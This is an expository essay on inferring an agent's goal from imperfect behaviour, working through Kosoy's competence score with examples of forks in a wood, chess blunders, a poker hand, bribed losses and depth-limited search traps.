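# Inferring a person's goal from imperfect behaviour: random slips, limited computation and hard tasks

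## Scoring how well behaviour serves a possible goal

Goal inference means working out what a person, an animal or a machine is trying to achieve from what it does. Economists do this when they infer preferences from purchases. Computer scientists write programs to do it and call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known goal and finds behaviour that serves it.

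The simplest way to infer a person's goal is to assume that they always do what best serves it. This makes the inference easy, but it treats every mistake as intentional. A traveller who boards the wrong train, for example, must have wanted to go where that train goes. To tell mistakes from intentions, we have to allow for people who pursue a goal badly, and then decide how badly someone can pursue a goal before it is better to conclude that they had a different one.

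Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposes a score for how well a person's behaviour fits a possible goal. The score is higher when fewer other ways of behaving would have served the goal at least as well. If there are few, the behaviour fits the goal too closely for chance, even if it was far from perfect. The score is lower for more complicated goals, because a complicated enough goal can fit any behaviour.

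### The parts of the score

Kosoy scores a policy, which is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation it could meet. A policy may include chance ("at an amber light, stop nine times in ten"). Because it also covers situations that never come up, it contains more information than any record of what the person did. Suppose someone turns left or right, then sees a red or a green sign, then turns left or right again. There are four possible pairs of turns but eight policies, because each first turn can be combined with four ways of responding to the signs. An observer sees only what the person did in the situations that arose and has to guess the rest of the policy. Kosoy's formulas take the whole policy as given, which is a large idealisation for humans.

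In this literature, a goal is a utility function, which gives each possible course of events a number for how well it serves the goal. "Reach the station" might become a function that gives 1 to every course of events in which the person arrives and 0 to the rest. "Reach the station, the sooner the better" would give higher numbers to earlier arrivals. How the function scores near misses is also part of the goal, and it matters a good deal.

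The same policy can lead to different outcomes, depending on how the world responds. A prior over environments is a probability distribution over the ways the world could respond. A policy's expected utility is its average utility across these responses, weighted by their probabilities. This average doesn't depend on which response actually occurs, so someone who leaves their umbrella at home when the chance of rain is one in fifty has a good policy even if they get soaked.

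The score also compares the policy with a baseline, which is a probability distribution over the policies the person might have followed if the goal had played no part. A uniform baseline makes every option at every step equally likely. A simplicity baseline gives more probability to policies that shorter programs produce, so "always turn left" is far more likely than any particular jumble of lefts and rights.

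With these pieces, the competence score g of a policy π for a goal U is

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[ EU(π′) ≥ EU(π) ]

where π′ is a policy drawn at random from the baseline and EU is expected utility under the prior. So one finds the share of baseline policies that serve the goal at least as well as the observed policy, and converts the share to bits. A share of one half gives 1 bit, a quarter gives 2, and 1/1024 gives 10. A goal that is indifferent to everything gives a share of 1, because every policy does equally well by it, and hence a score of 0.

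The penalty for complexity is K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the goal, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language changes K(U) by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to another. This constant hardly matters for goals that take thousands of bits to state, but it could be much larger than K(U) itself for a goal of two or three bits, so any small example has to begin by fixing a code.

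The competence score minus the description cost is the net score, and the weight on a goal is 2 to the power of the net score:

weight(U) ∝ 2^(g(π | U) − K(U))

Each extra bit doubles the weight given to a goal. Turning these weights into probabilities requires dividing by their sum over every possible goal, which nobody can compute. The sum cancels in the ratio of two goals' probabilities, so it is not needed to compare them.

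### Ten forks

A walker crosses a wood and passes ten forks, turning left or right at each. The wood has four exits on the far side, A to D, and each has its own route, a list of ten turns. The walker learns nothing on the way that would change the plan, so a policy is one of the 1,024 possible lists of ten turns. The baseline is uniform over these policies. For a walker who wants exit A, the utility of a walk is the number of turns that match A's route.

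The walker turns the right way for A at eight of the ten forks. Of the 1,024 possible lists of turns, 45 match A's route at exactly eight forks, 10 at nine and one at all ten. So 56 lists do at least as well, a share of 56/1024 or about 5.5 per cent, which gives a competence score of 4.2 bits. A perfect walk would have scored 10 bits, so the two wrong turns lower the score by more than half. Even so, a walker who tossed a coin at each fork would do this well only about one time in 18.

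The result depends on whether a failed walk gets partial credit. If only arrival counts, a walk with two wrong turns has utility zero. All 1,024 lists do at least as well, so g is 0 and the failure gives no information about the goal.

Exit B is a rival goal, meaning a different goal that might explain the same behaviour. Its route agrees with A's at five forks and differs at the other five. How well the walk serves B depends on where the two wrong turns fell, because a wrong turn for A is also wrong for B where the routes agree but correct for B where they differ. The 45 ways to place two wrong turns among ten forks fall into three groups.

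| Errors that fall where the routes differ | Ways to place them | Forks matched with B | Share that does as well for B | Odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 968/1024 | 17 to 1 |
| One | 25 | 5 | 638/1024 | 11 to 1 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 176/1024 | 3 to 1 |

The odds are the ratio of the two shares. With one error on each kind of fork, they are 638 divided by 56, or a little over 11 to 1. The description lengths cancel because naming B takes as many bits as naming A. Exit A stays ahead wherever the errors fall, but sometimes the odds are only 3 to 1, which is weak evidence. If errors fall at random, this happens two times in nine.

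At the same error rate, a longer walk makes the goal easier to infer. Someone who chooses correctly for A at 80 of 100 forks has the same error rate as someone who gets 8 of 10 right, but a competence score of about 31 bits, because only about one random walk in 1.8 billion does at least as well.

### The contrived goal

Goals other than the exits also fit the walker's behaviour. Suppose the walker wanted to make exactly the ten turns they made, including the wrong ones. Only one list of turns in 1,024 does as well by that standard, so g is 10 bits, more than double the score for exit A. This is a contrived goal, meaning one that rewards exactly the observed behaviour and nothing else. Anyone can construct such a goal for any behaviour, including that of a rock.

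Subtracting the description cost takes the advantage away. Naming one of four exits costs 2 bits, which leaves exit A with a net score of 2.2. Writing out ten left-or-right turns costs 10 bits, which leaves the contrived goal with nothing. It costs as much to describe as it earns. Exit A comes out ahead by about 4.6 to 1, in spite of the errors. (Writing the two wrong turns into goal A as exceptions does no better, because saying which turns they were uses up the bits gained by fitting them.)

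Under a simplicity baseline, a policy that takes K(π) bits to specify has a probability of roughly 2^−K(π), so a goal that only this policy satisfies has a competence score of about K(π). The obvious way to specify that goal is to specify the policy and add a few bits that mean "reward this", which makes its description length about K(π) too. The net score, competence minus description length, is therefore close to zero whatever the behaviour was. A goal gets a high net score only if it is much shorter than any policy that serves it equally well. With a uniform baseline and a very long record, the contrived goal can still get a high net score, because ten thousand choices may follow from a rule much shorter than ten thousand bits.

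When Kosoy first proposed a score of this kind, a reader objected that any policy can pass for the pursuit of a reward, because a small wrapper program can reward following that policy. The resulting goal is almost exactly as long as the policy. Kosoy agreed, but said this was the reason to reject the contrived goal, since its score stays near zero. Goals get a high score when they are far shorter than the policies they justify. She disagrees on the same ground with Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who argue that behaviour alone cannot settle what an agent wants.

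Contrived beliefs, like contrived goals, can make behaviour look well chosen. If the walker was sure that every other route ended in a pit, the route they took was the best one for anyone who wanted to stay alive, whichever exit they had in mind. Kosoy's early version therefore penalises odd beliefs too. The penalty, in bits, grows with the distance between the walker's prior and a standard prior that favours simple environments.

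The worry is older than Kosoy's work. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined thirty coin tosses that produce a random-looking string, and asked how anyone could know that no mind had wanted that string. He answered that telling someone what a mind wants and how powerful it is should let them describe later events more briefly, and that the saving should exceed the length of what they were told. He also required that talk of wanting do better than a description that leaves it out, a condition that the contrast between A and the contrived goal does not capture. A coin that always lands heads might be said to want heads, but "it always lands heads" is just as short and predicts just as much, so there is no reason to bring in wanting.

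### How the formula changed

The counting also comes from Yudkowsky, who used it to score outcomes. He ranked all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, took the fraction that rank at least as high as the one that happened, and defined optimization power as minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) illustrates the rule with someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the fraction is a quarter and the score is 2 bits.

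A score for outcomes cannot separate skill from luck. Later in the same post, Yudkowsky suggests scoring the plan instead. If we know what a plan would probably lead to and have a utility function rather than just a ranking of outcomes, we can measure how unlikely it is that a plan picked at random from all possible plans would have an expected utility at least as high. This measure is the competence score in different notation.

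Kosoy's 2020 note on goal-directed intelligence takes up the same idea, but compares complexities instead of measuring a share of policies. A policy has intelligence of at least g if, for some goal and some prior, every policy that does at least as well is at least g bits more complex than the goal and the prior together. She points out that, for a fixed goal and prior, this is essentially Yudkowsky's measure with the policy itself treated as the outcome and each policy given a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity.

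That version had a problem, because a program can consist of a goal plus the instruction "find the best policy for this goal and follow it". Such a program does as well as anyone could, yet it is only a fixed number of bits longer than the goal (and the prior, if that has to be included). So nobody's score can rise above a small constant, however clever they are.

Kosoy first solved this problem by counting computation as well as program length. Her complexity measure adds up the length of the program, the time and memory needed to run the finished policy, and the time and memory needed to produce it, which she compares to the resources used in training. Each resource has a weight, and the times enter as logarithms, so searching through every string of n bits adds about as much to the measure as writing n bits down in advance. The instruction "find the best policy" is short, but it now counts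 as very complex because of the computation it requires. She later noticed that the score also makes sense without counting computation if the prior is the Solomonoff prior, which includes every environment a program could generate and favours the simple ones. Nobody can compute that prior exactly, so no program can carry out the instruction. The version that counts computation looks like the better guide for humans, since most human tasks are hard because of the work involved, not because the instructions are long.

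In 2021 Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that are part of the physical universe. The usual set-up separates the agent from its environment, and the two exchange actions and observations. A hypothesis in the new theory describes the whole universe, and the mathematics then determines which computations that universe runs. Definition 1.6 of the article scores an agent that is itself one of those computations. The agent is a program that fixes a policy, and the score compares this policy with others the program might have followed, drawn from a baseline that now appears explicitly in the formula. The score is again a share of policies, but the inequality is reversed because the definition uses losses, where lower is better. In the original theory, running more computations could never increase the loss, which conflicts with the ordinary view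 that some things are worse than nothing happening. Kosoy has since reported a solution that she considers satisfactory.

In 2022, Kosoy used these scores to infer goals in PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), an outline of an AI system that finds its user and helps them. The system has to estimate the user's goal, and the outline makes the probability of a goal U proportional to 2^−K(U) divided by the share of policies that do at least as well as the user's. This is the weight 2^(g − K(U)) written as a fraction. PreDCA also uses the net score to identify agents. Many programs could have produced the user's behaviour, and the system chooses the one with the highest net score.

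The probability in PreDCA's formula is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as the agent's. One summary of PreDCA wrongly describes it as the chance that a random policy does worse, which would give worse behaviour a higher score. Of the 1,024 walks through the wood, 968 do worse for exit A than the one with eight correct turns, so using that share would give the walker a score of 0.08 bits. A flawless walk would score even lower, and the worst possible walk, wrong at every fork, would get an infinite score because no walk does worse.

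The latest version, from 2023, is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). It drops the share of policies and returns to the 2020 approach. For each pairing of a goal with a prior, it takes the length of the shortest program whose policy does at least as well as the observed one, and subtracts the joint description length of the goal and prior. The agent's score is the highest value over all pairings. Under a simplicity baseline, the two approaches are closely related. The shortest program that does as well makes up a good part of the share, but longer programs that do as well add to the share and so lower the score. The share-based score is therefore at most ADAM's, up to a constant. Whether the gap can grow without limit is an open question.

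ADAM gives low scores for easy tasks. In the wood, "follow the route to A" is a program of 2 bits, given a code that already contains the map. The goal also takes 2 bits, and ADAM counts only the bits the program needs beyond those of the goal, so the walker's net score is zero. ADAM can also give low scores for hard tasks. A reader of Kosoy's article pointed out that a short program can do very well at a goal by running an extremely long search, yet score low because its complexity is low. Kosoy accepted the point. She regards this form of ADAM as a toy model, and expects a realistic one to count computing resources, as her 2020 measure did. She also conjectures that a perfectly competent policy determines its goal almost uniquely, although the conjecture as she first stated it is false.

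### Errors as low competence

Every version that weighs goals uses 2^g in place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, which is the probability of the behaviour given the goal. But 2^g comes from the chance of doing this well *or better* without the goal. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post compared this with the fallacy behind p-values. If every optimiser were known to achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits would be evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though chance produces something that good only once in 1,024 tries.

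The same commenter noted that the objection doesn't apply if an agent that has the goal is equally likely to have any level of competence. The chance that a baseline policy reaches a given level halves with each extra bit, so the ratio of the agent's probability to the baseline's doubles, which gives the weight 2^g. The formula therefore implicitly assumes that a person is as likely to be astonishingly good at what they want as to be middling. This does no harm for ten forks, but for a whole human life it favours any simple goal at which the person would have to be superhuman.

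*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), a post by scholars of the research training programme MATS, tries to put the formula from PreDCA to practical use. The scholars want an AI system to learn its operator's goal from its own model of the world. They share the worry about superhuman scores, and say in a footnote that the weight should probably rise fast as g increases and then fall beyond some point, because people are intelligent but not perfect. They also doubt that one bit of competence should count the same as one bit of description, and would set the ratio by trying the method on simpler agents. A search for high scores across the whole world model might find chess programs or thermometers before the operator, so they need a separate step to recognise the human.

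They handle human error by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want, and that what they want has a fairly short description. They do not assume that people have a utility function in their heads. They admit that their assumptions could be wrong, because the simple goal that best fits someone's behaviour might be one that would horrify that person if it were achieved, and they treat this as an empirical question. They support their case with argument rather than measurement, apart from a toy implementation with very small sets of goals, policies and environments.

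The argument is strongest for unstructured errors, where no short rule predicts where they occur or what form they take. For example, a walker's wrong turns at two arbitrary forks are unstructured, but wrong turns at every fork with a bakery are not, because adding "unless there is a bakery" to a goal makes it only slightly more complex. The MATS scholars expect the operator's irrationality, taken as a whole, to resemble the arbitrary wrong turns. They think that as the system's model of the operator improves, its estimate should converge on the right goal even if the operator is irrational in many ways, because a lower g explains the irrationality better than "weird complexities and exceptions" in the utility function.

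## A chess player who tries to win and loses

Under Kosoy's score, the goal "lose" gets almost no bits from a lost chess game, because someone who picked moves at random would lose to almost any opponent. A program that took every result as intended would instead conclude that the player had set out to lose. Any good moves the player made before losing are evidence of trying to win, because a random player would have found very few of them.

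The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar point about Go in a 2017 talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. His example was Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, who lost a match to DeepMind's program AlphaGo by four games to one in March 2016 (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Lee wanted to win, but "he took an action that lost the game". Russell concluded that a machine can still learn what people want from such behaviour, but that it has to reason back from the action to the preference "through a model of human cognition" that includes human limitations. He warned that this would be "a very complicated model".

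The competence score needs only a ranking of the moves Lee could have made, which is simpler than a model of his mind. The ranking has to come from a better player than the person being studied. In the last game of the match, AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake, but Hassabis wrote that it could equally have been a creative new idea.

### Forty moves

In a simplified chess game with invented figures, a player makes 40 moves, each chosen from 30 legal moves. Three of the 30 hold the position, meaning that they keep the best result the player could still force, and the other 27 are blunders. The player finds a holding move 36 times but loses the game because of four blunders. In real chess, the number of good moves changes from turn to turn, and after a losing blunder the player has no win or draw left to preserve until the opponent also errs.

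If the goal "win" gave credit only for the result of this one game, the player would earn nothing, like the walker who never reached exit A. But expected utility averages over all the opponents the player might have faced, and some of them would have let a blunder go unpunished. The fewer the blunders, the more of these opponents the player would have beaten. So we can rank players by how many holding moves they find, and ask how often a random player would find at least 36:

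Pr[at least 36 of 40] = Σ C(40, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 36 to 40

C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 40 moves hold. The sum is about 6.1 × 10⁻³², which gives "win" a competence score of 103.7 bits. A flawless game would score 133 bits. The first blunder lowers the score by 8.5 bits and the fourth by 6.4, so the player could make many more blunders and still leave evidence of trying to win. Even a beginner who held the position only 8 times in 40 would score 4.6 bits, because a random player holds it 4 times on average.

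The ranking is the opposite for the goal "lose". Every player with 36 or fewer holding moves serves that goal at least as well as this player, which includes all but about one in 10³³ random players. The score for "lose" is therefore effectively zero. The two goals take about the same number of bits to describe, since one is the other with the sign reversed, so "win" leads by about 104 bits even though the player lost the game.

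Now suppose another player wants to lose, and makes a losing move all 40 times. The chance that a random player does the same is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent, which gives "lose" 6.1 bits. "Win" gets 0 bits, so the odds correctly favour "lose" by about 68 to 1. This is much weaker evidence than the 133 bits that an equally consistent player who wanted to win would give "win", because most of the available moves were losing ones, and a player who always chooses them looks much like one who moves at random.

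The asymmetry depends on how many of the legal moves are bad. If we reverse the figures, so that only 3 moves in 30 are blunders, a player who blunders on every move gives 133 bits of evidence for "lose", and a flawless player gives 6 bits for "win". So the toy game fairly represents a chess player only if real positions are dangerous and real players are much better than chance at handling them.

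### How far real players are from random

In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* (2006), Guid and Bratko compared world champions of different eras by how far their moves deviated on average from those of the chess program Crafty. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth set out to measure playing strength from the quality of a player's moves instead of the results of the games. They had engines evaluate positions to great depth, to serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide to what the human should have done.

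Regan and Haworth's model gives each player two parameters, sensitivity and consistency. Roughly, sensitivity describes how small a difference between two moves the player can notice, and consistency describes how reliably the player avoids very bad moves. The slides for *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* call this a "fallible agent" model. It takes the player's parameters and the engine's values for the available moves, and returns a probability for each move. They then fitted their formulas to large sets of tournament games by players with a range of Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, based on results.

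The method works on lost games as well as won ones, so it can show that the loser played well. Yang's *Rating Your Moves*, a Columbia University project that won a research award in 2025, applies the same idea in machine learning. It treats every move in millions of online games as evidence of the player's rating, and the estimate improves as the game goes on. All of these studies estimate players' skill on the assumption that they want to win. To infer a player's goal, we have to estimate the goal and the skill together.

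For a comparison with random play, the most useful study is *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016). It used tablebases rather than engines, because an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result. A tablebase is a complete solution of every position with few enough pieces, in this case at most six, and it shows for certain whether a position is won, drawn or lost with best play. A move counts as a blunder if it makes that result worse for the player.

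The data came from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server, most of them extremely fast, and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. Positions with six pieces or fewer gave 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 top-level ones. The researchers left out positions that were already lost, because no move can make a lost position worse.

They then computed what they called the blunder potential of each position, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. This is also the rate at which a random player would blunder there, so it supplies the uniform baseline that the competence score needs. Real players blundered much less often. The researchers found that a simple model fitted the general shape of the data well. In this model a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, which makes the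 blunder rate

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

where β is the blunder potential. The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players.

A random mover has c = 1, and a player who prefers blunders has c below 1. So c measures a player's skill and whether the player is trying to avoid blunders or make them. The table shows the formula's blunder rates for both groups, for a random mover, and for a hypothetical player who seeks blunders as skilfully as the amateurs avoid them (c = 1/15).

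| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Random mover | Amateurs | Top players | Hypothetical player trying to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% | 99.3% |

The toy game is in the bottom row, with 27 blunders among 30 moves. Its player blundered 10 per cent of the time, which corresponds to c = 81, so this losing player plays nearly as well as elite tournament players.

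An amateur with c = 15 would hold the position on about 25 of 40 moves. That is still 50 bits of evidence that the player is trying to win, because only about one random player in 10¹⁵ would do as well.

Most amateurs have ratings between 1000 and 2000, and the fitted value of 15 is an average over all of them. Even the weaker ones do much better than random movers. Anderson and colleagues report that players rated 1200 blunder less often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.3 than players rated 2700 do in positions with a potential of 0.9. On the fitted curve, top players blunder about 8 per cent of the time in the harder positions. Players rated 1200 therefore probably blunder less than 8 per cent of the time in the easier ones, where a random mover would blunder 30 per cent of the time.

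These figures come from endgames with few pieces, and nobody can compute equivalent figures exactly for a crowded board. The blunder count also doesn't measure whether a player sets problems for the opponent. In a drawn position, that is what distinguishes a player who hopes to win from one who would be content with a draw, since both can avoid every blunder.

We can also infer very little about a player from a single blunder. The researchers trained a program to pick out the blunders from a set of decisions, half of which were blunders. Given only the blunder potential, the program was right 73 per cent of the time. Given only the two players' ratings, it was right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Given all the facts about the position's difficulty, it was right 75 per cent of the time, and adding the ratings did not improve this. Raising the blunder potential by 0.2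 increased the blunder rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points, although a player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200.

The researchers compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what people do by their character when their situation explains it better. Inferring a wish to lose from one bad move is the same kind of mistake. Rating did help when the researchers compared players in exactly the same position, giving 62 per cent accuracy, so the person does matter once the situation is fixed.

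Players who choose well on nearly every move still lose many games. *Playing Strength*, a page on the ChessProgramming wiki, reports the chess programmer Tord Romstad's explanation that practical strength depends mainly on a player's worst moves, rather than the best or average ones. One blunder can undo 39 good moves. The result of a game therefore depends on a few moves, even though every move gives evidence about the player's goal.

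### Losing on purpose

This helps a player who has been paid to lose and doesn't want anyone to notice. Suppose they find a holding move 39 times in the toy game and deliberately blunder once, when the opponent is sure to take advantage. A random player holds the position at least 39 times with probability 3.6 × 10⁻³⁸, so "win" scores 124.4 bits and "lose" scores zero. The honest player who lost with four blunders scored only 104 bits for "win", so by this measure the cheat appears keener to win than the honest player.

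More careful arithmetic will not fix this, because 39 good moves are strong evidence of an effort to find good moves, and the cheat did make that effort. The cheat wanted to lose while seeming to try, which plain "lose" describes poorly. We can write this as a goal that rewards exactly one blunder and good moves everywhere else. About as many random players satisfy it as satisfy "at most one blunder", so it also scores 124.4 bits. But it takes more bits to describe than "win", so "win" stays ahead by the number of bits in the extra clause.

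The table suggests that a blunder is much stronger evidence that a player is losing on purpose in an easy position than in a hard one. Where 10 per cent of the moves are blunders, an honest amateur blunders about 0.7 per cent of the time, so a blunder is about 136 times as likely from someone who means to make one. Where 90 per cent of the moves are blunders, the honest amateur blunders 37.5 per cent of the time and the ratio falls to less than 3, so a cheat would do better to wait for a hard position.

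Even a strange blunder in an easy-looking position may be an honest mistake. Anderson and colleagues unexpectedly found common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. They considered whether the stronger players were deliberately giving something up for a later advantage on the board, but rejected the idea. In each of their examples the player already had a forced win, and the worst possible result was a draw, so there was no better result to gain. This does not rule out an advantage away from the board, such as a bribe, but bribes would be an odd explanation for a pattern across thousands of quick amateur games.

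Human observers are not especially good at this either. Chess players saw pairs of positions, with the ratings and the time left, and judged in which of the two the player had blundered. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers, of which 69 per cent were right. The program, which relied almost entirely on the blunder potential, was right 79 per cent of the time on the same kind of question.

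### Alice, Bob and the last bet

Stuart Armstrong uses a poker example, which he credits to Xavier O'Rourke, to argue that a person's goal can stay hidden even in an ordinary situation. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold 'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Alice has four tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the one pair of private cards that gives him a straight flush. Bob has raised, and Alice can only call, matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold, giving him the pot.

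Alice may think Bob is very unlikely to hold that one pair, or she may have noticed how confidently he has been betting and think he probably does hold it. She may want to win money, or she may want to go home with Bob and think he will be more receptive if he wins. Armstrong's table lists what she does in each case.

| | Alice thinks Bob has the weaker hand | Alice thinks Bob has the winning pair |
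|---|---|---|
| Alice wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| Alice wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

If she calls, she either wants the money and thinks she is ahead, or wants Bob to win and thinks she is behind. If she folds, she either wants the money and thinks she is behind, or wants Bob to win and thinks she is ahead. Her choice rules out some combinations of belief and goal, but it does not rule out any belief or goal on its own.

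The competence score cannot separate the explanations of this hand either. There are two options and one is best, so each explanation that fits scores 1 bit. The comparison then depends on the number of bits needed to describe Alice's goal and on Kosoy's penalty for odd beliefs. Alice can see seven cards, so Bob could hold any of 990 pairs, and going by the deal alone, the chance that he has the winning one is 1 in 990. The penalty for believing that he does is about 10 bits, though it is smaller once we account for his confident betting.

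This makes the call fairly easy to interpret. "She wants money and thinks she is ahead" requires no unusual belief and has a short goal, whereas the other explanation requires a surprising belief and presumably a longer goal. The fold is harder to interpret, because Alice either wants money and holds the surprising belief, or has the longer goal and believes the obvious thing. The two explanations may differ in length by only a few bits, and changing the programming language could reverse which is shorter.

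Armstrong considers some obvious replies. Watching how Alice plays the rest of the evening may not reveal her motive, because an Alice who wants Bob might play hard for money in earlier hands so that Bob enjoys beating a worthy opponent more. Asking her may not help either, because people have strong reasons to mislead others about their poker strategy and whom they find attractive. Armstrong accepts that giving her more options, such as raising, might separate the four cases in the table, but we would then have to consider more beliefs and motives, including mixtures of money and Bob.

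His argument is convincing for any record that an observer is likely to have, but less so for Alice's whole policy. If Alice wants Bob to win, she has no reason to fold four tens to a stranger. The two goals therefore lead to different behaviour at a table without Bob, and an observer who never sees her at such a table lacks the evidence to tell them apart.

### When losing pays

People often deal with this kind of uncertainty by continuing to watch. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell describes someone who goes up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes the money. Anyone would say that they are withdrawing cash. Then the person takes a few steps back and does it again, which is odd, so perhaps they are trying to get round the withdrawal limit. Then we notice someone filming them and realise that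 they are acting in a film. The movements at the machine were the same under all three explanations, and we could tell them apart only by the surroundings.

The relevant fact about the chess player's surroundings is who stands to gain from a loss. Suppose a player loses 5 of 20 games, and these are exactly the 5 games in which somebody had paid for a loss. This time we count only results, so "win" gives one point for each game won. The rival goal, "win unless someone has paid you to lose", gives one point for each game won when nobody had paid for a loss and one for each game lost when somebody had.

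Let q be the very small chance that a random player wins a game. A random player does as well as our player at "win" by winning any 15 of the 20 games. There are 15,504 ways to choose those 15 games, so the probability is about 15,504 × q¹⁵. To do as well at the rival goal, a random player has to win the 15 unpaid games and lose the other five. The probability of this is about q¹⁵, because a random player almost always loses the other five. The rival goal therefore gets about 15,504 times the weight, or 13.9 bits more, however small q is.

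The rival goal also takes longer to describe. If the clause about payment is one of 1,000 equally likely conditions that we might have attached to "win", it takes 10 bits to specify, and the rival goal is then favoured by about 15 to 1. If there had been only three paid games, and the player had lost those three and no others, the results would favour the rival goal by 10.2 bits, and the two goals would be about equally probable.

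Real cheats also lose some games honestly, which weakens the evidence. If our player lost the five paid games and three of the unpaid ones, the rival goal would gain only 8.1 bits, too few to offset the penalty for its extra clause. But that penalty applies only once. If the player played 40 games and lost all ten paid ones and six of the other thirty, the rival goal would gain 16.7 bits and be favoured by about 100 to 1.

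The 10-bit penalty also guards against reading too much into coincidences. With enough possible conditions to choose from, such as the weather, the day of the week or the colour of the opponent's shirt, an investigator can always find one that matches a player's losses. If there are 1,000 conditions to try, a match with a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising by luck is no evidence.

The answer depends on our choice to count only results. If we went back to counting moves, the 39 good moves in each thrown game would add about 124 bits in favour of "win" and nothing in favour of a rival goal of simply losing the paid games. However closely the payments matched the losses, that match could not make up the difference. To compete, the rival goal would have to be losing those games while appearing to try to win.

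## A chess player with little time to think

In the 40-move toy game, the four blunders could have come on any move. Real players choose moves by looking ahead, and when they stop too early, their mistakes are much less random. They miss whatever lies just beyond the point where they stopped, and will miss it again if they stop at the same point.

Vladimir Kramnik lost a game in the 2008 world championship match against Viswanathan Anand after making a capture that seemed to leave him a pawn ahead once the exchanges were over. Five moves later Anand played a knight move that Kramnik had not foreseen, and Kramnik resigned. Regan (2015), in *Depth of Satisficing*, reports that the chess engine Stockfish rated the capture as good at search depths 9 to 14 and found the knight move at depth 15. Regan thinks that Kramnik stopped looking ahead once he had seen far enough to be satisfied that his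 advantage held.

### Mistakes that repeat

Regan and his student Tamal Biswas looked for the same pattern in over 1.08 million moves from more than 17,500 tournament games. For each mistake, they compared the engine's values for the move played and the best move at each search depth. The mistake often looks better at low depths, until the engine rates the best move higher at some greater depth. This crossover depth rose steadily with the players' ratings, from near zero for novices to just above 10 for the world's best. It was also lower for moves 26 to 40, when players are often short of time, than for moves 9 to 25. People search differently from engines, so a crossover at depth 10 doesn't mean that a grandmaster looks exactly that far ahead.

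Chess players have many chances to make this kind of mistake. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, define a level-k trap as the position after a move that lets the opponent force a win within k turns, counting both players' turns. A full search k + 1 turns deep exposes the trap, but a shallower one may not. In positions from 200 grandmaster games, they found traps of level 5 or lower in about 12 per cent of those 47 turns into the game.

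Mistakes also differ from person to person in a consistent way. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, started from Maia, a neural network that predicts the moves of typical players at a given rating, and trained a separate copy on the games of each of 400 players. To identify who had played a set of 100 games, they chose the player whose copy predicted the moves best. This was right 98.3 per cent of the time, and 98.9 per cent when they used only the blunders. Openings explain part of the success, because players reach the same early positions again and again. When the first 30 turns of each game were removed, accuracy using all the remaining moves from 100 games fell to 55 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent for random guessing.

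Players also share some mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the paper that introduced Maia, found it easier to predict whether more than a tenth of the players who reached a common position would blunder there than whether a single player would. Neither study tested the same person repeatedly in one position with the same time left, so the evidence that a player will repeat a particular mistake is indirect, though it is hard to reconcile with random slips.

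In the three-minute amateur games that Anderson and colleagues studied, the blunder rate was almost flat until about ten seconds remained, then rose sharply. Even with 8 to 12 seconds left, players rated in the 1500s blundered less often than similar players who had over a minute left but faced positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even in the same position, presumably because people think longest when they don't know what to do. So whether a player has little time to think depends on the position as well as the clock.

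### A goal that fits the traps

Regular mistakes are a problem for the competence score. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hurried player faces 100 positions, each with 30 legal moves, 3 of which hold the position. The player looks two moves ahead and plays whatever seems best, which is enough to find a holding move in 90 positions. Each of the other ten contains a three-move trap, a losing move that seems best to anyone looking two moves ahead and bad to anyone looking three. The player falls into all ten.

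Under a uniform baseline, "win" gets 256.5 bits, calculated as in the 40-move game but for at least 90 holding moves out of 100. The rival goal "win, but fall into three-move traps" gives a point for each ordinary position held and each trap move played. The player gets all 100 points, which a random player would do with probability 0.1⁹⁰ × (1/30)¹⁰, so the rival goal gets 348.0 bits, 91.5 more than "win".

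About 44 of the extra bits come from predicting which ten positions the player would get wrong, and the other 47.5 from predicting which of the 27 losing moves the player would choose in each. If the mistakes had been unstructured, listing them would have used up the gain, as it did for the walker's wrong turns. But all ten traps are covered by one rule, which is to play the move that a two-move search puts first and a three-move search rejects. The goal "win" already includes the rules of chess, so the extra rule might take about 40 bits to state. The wrong goal would then lead by 51.5 bits, which is odds of about 3 × 10¹⁵ to 1.

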